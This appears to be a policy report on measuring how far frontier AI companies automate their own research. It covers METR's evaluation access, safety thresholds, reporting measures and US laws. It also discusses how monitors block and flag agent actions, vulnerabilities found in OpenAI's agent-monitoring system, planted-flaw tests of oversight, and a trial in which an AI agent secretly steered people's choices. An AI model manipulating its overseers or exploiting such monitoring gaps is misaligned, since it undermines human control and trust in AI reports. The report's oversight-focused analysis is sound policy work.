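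The amount a company redacts is a poor measure of its openness, because a company that shows evaluators little has little to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe an October review that Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal report. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then edit.

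A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR had no specific redactions to comment on in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, and readers saw only Anthropic's summaries of all three.

In August 2026, METR and Anthropic had also planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion. As a result, no outsider examined the company's own July snapshot, in which safety research received 6% of R&D compute. This may be a bigger loss than the redactions for anyone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up safety work as much as other research.

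Other companies have also given METR access, but for different purposes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the risk that agents inside the companies might act outside their control. No comparable study of research speed at Google or OpenAI appears to be public.

Anthropic has since widened outside evaluators' access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in mid-October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company can't veto what the six evaluators publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. These redactions can remove evidence that others would need to check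 a report.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. If that works, METR's conclusions will be better informed, but the public will still have to take them on trust. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody without the redacted evidence can repeat METR's analysis in full. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask for the complete report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary.

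### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment did let METR compare one of Anthropic's public statements with the evidence behind it. The public version of the August risk report described a significant speed-up of Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR reviewed the private version alongside its main study and calculated from the report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Brinsa.

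The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5%, and nobody can measure research acceleration that precisely. METR's own range is 1.3 to 3. A reader of the public statement could easily have imagined a figure like 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In the private version, Anthropic wrote that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. The public version kept the conclusion but left out most of this uncertainty.

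None of the weaker checks would have caught this, because the sentence contradicted nothing else Anthropic had published and an investor could hardly have sued over it. But the difference between a true figure slightly below 2 and one slightly above could easily determine whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR found it plausible that they had, though it agreed that the risk was low.

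METR's "about twice as fast" in November and Anthropic's August statement that AI had "not yet" doubled its research speed could both be right, because they use different baselines. METR compared the company's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic, as Benzinga reported, compared its research with how fast it would go without AI. On METR's figures, AI has multiplied the earlier pace by about 1.7. If AI had already made research 10% faster during that earlier period, its full effect would be about 1.8, still below 2.

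### Public traces of AI-written code

Some coding agents label their work in public codebases, and outsiders can search for these labels and count them without anyone's permission. In 2025, for example, Claude Code by default added a line to each commit message that named Claude as a co-author.

Such counts help track the spread of agents. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. But a single small edit can be enough for a project to count, so this figure doesn't measure the share of code that agents wrote.

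The tags also depend on settings. Claude Code users could turn theirs off, and a tool's maker can change the default for everyone. Suppose agents write 500 public commits a week and 80% of users leave the tag on, so that 400 commits carry it. If an update then turns the tag off by default and only 10% of users turn it back on, the count falls by seven-eighths to 50, even though agents still write 500 commits a week. A researcher who sees a sudden drop should therefore check the tool's release notes before looking for another explanation.

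An individual commit can also lose its tag when a programmer commits an agent's work by hand or edits the commit message before merging. The tag is ordinary text, and a person can type a co-author line into any message, so it doesn't prove who wrote the code.

Even perfect tags would reveal little about the private codebases of frontier AI companies, which hold the code for training models. The code these companies publish tends to be for customer tools, such as Codex. Epoch AI could study Codex's contributors because OpenAI publishes its code, but the engineers who build a coding tool may use agents very differently from those who keep a training run going. A company can also release a finished program as one large commit, without the history of who wrote what.

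Public contests and discoveries record results, so they measure something closer to progress than tags do. METR's *Notes* include an attempt to sort the contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun into human and agent work, and a study of whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have become more frequent. However, these cover only work that people chose to publish, while the best models inside a company may be months ahead of anything the public can use.

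### How to audit a code share

An audit could establish the AI-written share of private code without making the code public. It might work like this:

1. The company lists its codebases, chooses a past month, and gives the auditors a digital fingerprint of the code, which would expose any later changes to the record.
2. The auditors pick 1,000 of the month's merged lines at random and look up the change that each line belongs to.
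3. The company hands over the agent logs, autocomplete records and review history for those changes.
4. Two outside engineers, working separately, decide whether an agent wrote the line, a programmer accepted it from autocomplete, a person typed it, a conventional generator produced it, or someone moved it from elsewhere. They mark the line as unresolved if they can't tell.
5. A third engineer settles the disagreements, and the auditors publish the totals and how often the first two disagreed.

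The sample should consist of random lines because changes differ so much in size. If people merge 99 changes of 10 lines each in a month and an agent merges one change of 9,010 lines, the agent wrote 90% of the code but made only 1% of the changes. Auditors could get the same result by sampling changes, with each change's chance of being picked proportional to its length.

A sample of 1,000 lines is large enough to check a claim of "more than 90%". If the true share is 92%, the result would normally fall between about 90.3% and 93.7%, which would just support the claim. With 400 lines, the range would be about 89% to 95%, which is too wide for this claim but easily narrow enough to tell 80% from 90%.

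Lines whose author can't be identified would probably add more uncertainty than sampling error. If agents wrote 880 of the 1,000 sampled lines, people wrote 60, and the logs for the other 60 are missing, the auditors should report that agents wrote 88–94%, not pick a single figure within that range. The company could keep the range narrow by saving all its logs from the start of the month. It shouldn't know in advance which lines the auditors will pick.

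The auditors would also have to test the logs and their own judgment. Before the audit, the company could have a few dozen engineers make some changes entirely by hand and others entirely with agents, while an observer records which is which. Mixing these changes into the sample would show how often the classifiers mislabel a change. A company's records of its agents may also be incomplete. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that had monitored the company's internal agents up to July 2026. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its live systems.

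If each engineer spent 15 minutes on a line, the classification would take 500 hours. METR's assessment took roughly 1,100 hours of staff time, assuming a 40-hour week. An AI model could do some of the reading, as long as people checked a sample of its decisions. METR has already analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's Claude Code sessions, so it has some experience with logs on this scale.

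Confidentiality should be a smaller obstacle than it was for METR's assessment. The auditors could work on the company's computers and take away only totals. Anthropic already publishes the share of its code that AI writes, so it could hardly argue that an independent measurement of that share would help its rivals.

With a little more work, the auditors could learn more from the same sample. They could record whether a person read each change before it merged, check three months later whether the code was still in use, and ask experienced engineers to grade some of it. Automated tests are not enough to judge quality, since METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents produced for a standard coding benchmark.

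The 45-fold growth in code would be much easier to audit than the share written by AI, because it doesn't require agent logs. Version control still holds the commits from 2024. With those and the company's staff lists, auditors could count the lines in both periods by the same rules, calculate the growth for the median engineer as well as the average, and find out how much of it came from a few very large changes.

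## Use of the figures in safety thresholds and reporting rules

Frontier AI companies publish safety policies that link what their models can do to the precautions they plan to take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. None of them uses the share of code written by AI or the number of agents as a trigger.

### Anthropic's test of "dramatic acceleration"

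Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if automation could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

To find dramatic acceleration, Anthropic has to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate also has to be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, Anthropic has to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

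Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double the rate would be worth 9 × 9, or 81 times the compute, because the yearly gains multiply. Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

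On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. On 10 November, it said that it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the later statement is about where the company's research is going.

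Because the policy covers expected progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met before any one model had crossed it. This allows an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check an expectation against a public number.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, and publish risk reports with outside review. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should make a strong case that even attackers backed by a major state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unless its competitors do the same.

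Anthropic's own tests have become less useful for deciding such questions. A blog post on the company's summer risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and that Anthropic still rated the risk as low but with less confidence than before.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. As Chan and colleagues quote it, a model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months.

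Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027.

These thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. Suppose a company's researchers get three times as much done as in 2024, but a chip shortage limits its overall research pace to 1.8 times that of 2024. The company would probably be above OpenAI's High level, which measures researcher uplift, but below Anthropic's threshold, which measures research acceleration.

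### A code share as a warning sign

By the time AI starts to lead research, its share of the code can't rise much further. Redwood Research estimates that Claude wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in the autumn of 2025, and the share was more than 80% in May 2026. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the company's R&D work.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), quotes an Anthropic statement that Claude's share of merged code was above 90% by November. So the reported share rose by only about ten points between the spring, when Anthropic thought AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, and November, when the company declared its threshold met.

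In hindsight, a warning threshold of 90% AI-written merged code would have been crossed at roughly the right time, but nobody had a good reason to choose that figure in advance. Companies that do no AI research, such as the consumer finance company Chime, could also soon reach it.

The same share of AI-written code can also go with very different gains in productivity. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. A year later, when Anthropic had reached that share, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused most of that speedup, Anthropic's researchers were probably getting well over twice as much done.

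A low share of AI-written code is more informative than a high one. If AI writes a tenth of a company's code, the company has almost certainly not automated much of its research, except perhaps in one small team. A commenter on Redwood's post thought the share was worth tracking partly because it indicates how close companies are to automating research, which seems right for the early stages. Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter precautions, and a code share could serve as one. For example, a company might have to start keeping complete agent logs once agents write half of its merged code.

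Someone else would have to define the share, though, because a company that wanted to avoid the extra work could choose a narrow count.

The number of agents has no upper limit, but there is also no obvious level at which it becomes dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If every agent ran the whole time, that was 110,000 agent-workdays. At OpenAI's recent average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, 1,000 researchers would take about 19 working days to use as much. A regulator who saw only the total could mistake work on a single mathematics problem for a large increase in automated AI research.

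Chan and colleagues describe a problem that affects almost any measure of automation. AI could do nearly all research tasks while one human task, such as choosing the direction, still limits the pace. If that task took 5% of the original working time, the speed-up could not exceed 20 times under Amdahl's law. Automating it would remove that limit but raise an index of automated work by only five points.

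### Safety research inside a company-wide total

A company could have 900 researchers working on capabilities and 100 on safety. If AI makes the first group three times as productive and the second 1.5 times, the average uplift is 2.85 times, but safety's share of the company's research output falls from 10% to about 5%. The average would be the same if AI made everyone 2.85 times as productive, but safety's share would stay at 10%.

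The difference between faster safety research and faster capabilities research matters for deciding whether AI is still in the manageable range. Faster safety research is the main benefit of AI in that range, while faster capabilities research shortens the time safety researchers have to use it. Company-wide figures for the share of code written by AI or the number of agents don't separate the two.

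Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare safety and capabilities work directly, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI does each kind of research. Surveys are cheap and would reveal little to rivals, but they have the biases described earlier, and people may stop reporting a gain once they no longer think of the automated task as part of their job. The comparison could still be useful if safety and capabilities staff overestimate their gains by similar amounts.

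Most existing tests cover software engineering, so Chan and colleagues want new ones for safety tasks such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

### What companies could report instead

The table compares eight possible measures. Chan and colleagues proposed the first three in March 2026, Anthropic published the next two in September, and Apollo Research proposed the last three in November. Anthropic also reports how it divides its compute.

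| Measure | What it would take | Main weakness | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in safety teams and other teams | Regular staff surveys | People misjudge their own productivity | Little |
| How researchers spend their time | Software that classifies what is on their screens | Misses thinking away from the computer and raises privacy concerns | Which work AI does well and, in a detailed breakdown, the company's priorities |
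| How compute is divided | A label for every job on the company's chips | Companies may use different categories | A lot about resources and strategy |
| Share of R&D that AI leads | A sample of tasks and an AI judge | The judge can be wrong | Little from the total, more from a breakdown |
| Agent actions that monitors block or flag | Monitoring software | A low number can mean good agents or poor monitors | Little |
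| Planted flaws that nobody catches | Staged faults in real work | Reviewers may notice they are in a test | Where oversight is weak |
| Compute that agents can use without approval | A record of permissions | Written rules may differ from practice | How the company runs its experiments |
| Decisions that only people may make | A public list and a record of violations | People may approve without thinking | Little from a general list |

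Time records could show both automation and reduced scrutiny of AI-written code. If researchers move from writing code to checking it, AI has taken over part of their work. If agents then produce five times as much code while people still spend eight hours a week checking it, each line gets a fifth of the checking time. Chan and colleagues expect time tracking to get easier because AI can classify the activities.

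Information on how a company divides its compute is harder to share. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute a company uses to run models for its own staff, especially relative to what it uses to serve customers. If both grow together, the company may simply be getting bigger. But they rate this information as highly sensitive, and note that many frontier AI companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

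Anthropic limited what it disclosed by publishing percentages for one week instead of totals. According to IT之家, the company warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't show the full effort that goes into it. A company could also raise that share by relabelling some of its other work as safety research.

Compute's share of all R&D spending would be easier to calculate, because accountants could work it out from existing records. Chan and colleagues expect this share to rise as AI replaces labour, but chip prices affect it too. If a company spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on everything else, the share is 80%. If chips then become 50% more expensive, the share rises to 86% even if automation hasn't increased.

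According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Since the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

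That could be enough if the monitors reliably chose the right 50, but the published counts don't show whether they do. A worse monitor would also block and flag fewer actions, so the figures could appear to improve while oversight got worse.

### Who sets the direction, and who approves it

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to measure oversight by planting flaws, such as a hidden way to break into a program, in the work that agents produce. Each company would report what fraction of the flaws got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The test would take staff time, and the company would have to remove every planted flaw afterwards. It would probably overstate how well oversight normally works, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

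They also propose measuring how long people take to deal with a problem. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run was stopped two and a half hours after that, so nearly 90% of the delay came after a person started reviewing. A large incident could take much longer. At Anthropic's rate of 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

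For research direction, Apollo Research wants companies to report the automation level of each type of task, and whether AI leads every task in any line of research. This would reveal a fully automated team that a company-wide average could hide. Companies would also report how much compute agents can use for experiments without approval. An agent that chooses its own research question is more dangerous if it can also start a large training run.

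Authorisation is a separate matter, because agents could choose every experiment while people still decided whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people, such as approving large training runs or weakening the monitoring of agents, and to report any that an agent made anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions, but it has not said which ones.

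A list is easy to produce, but it doesn't show whether the approval reflects independent judgment. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. This figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without the agent's influence. To test the approval, Apollo suggests giving managers some deliberately bad proposals and counting how many they reject.

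The report sometimes overstates how far companies have gone. Its summary treats the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic, from under 1% to 26%, as a sign that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and model release decisions to AI. But people still approve the output of AI-led work, and the report later says that people keep control of the major decisions. Apollo also tests companies' AI monitors, so it might gain work from the standard it proposes.

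Governments could collect the most sensitive measures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Chan and colleagues suggest this for compute, AI's part in major decisions, and incidents in which agents tried to subvert research. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a company where AI leads far more of the work than elsewhere. If AI led 5% of the work at each of four companies and 80% at a fifth, the average would be 20%.

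### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These risks include a model getting around oversight, as Chan and colleagues note. Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law does not require them to report how much of their research is done by AI.

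New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A similar Illinois law, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the EU's AI Office safety and security reports on their models.

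Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules largely do not require companies to give specific information on how much of their AI research they have handed over to AI. California may change this. In a report dated 16 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic already does. Lawmakers would have to specify how companies weight tasks, or the results would not be comparable.

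Several bills in the US Congress also deal with advanced AI, and Pistillo and colleagues cite four that bear on automated research.

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bill on self-improving AI (August 2026) | George Whitesides | Monitor AI systems that improve themselves |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Jay Obernolte | Require safety frameworks and give the commerce secretary emergency powers |
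| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Ted Lieu | Give the homeland security secretary emergency powers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Josh Hawley | Set up a federal testing programme that would also develop plans for containing dangerous AI |

Whitesides's bill comes closest to a reporting rule for self-improving AI, since the government could hardly monitor such systems without information from the companies. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks could also cover automated research. Apollo Research wants a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common reporting standard that companies could use under any of these laws.

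Emergency powers are of little use if officials learn about a problem too late. Anthropic said it had met its threshold eight days after saying it might soon do so, and the public found out because the company updated a filing for its planned share sale. A company not planning a stock market listing would have had no such filing, and a quarterly summary could have reached California's officials almost three months later.
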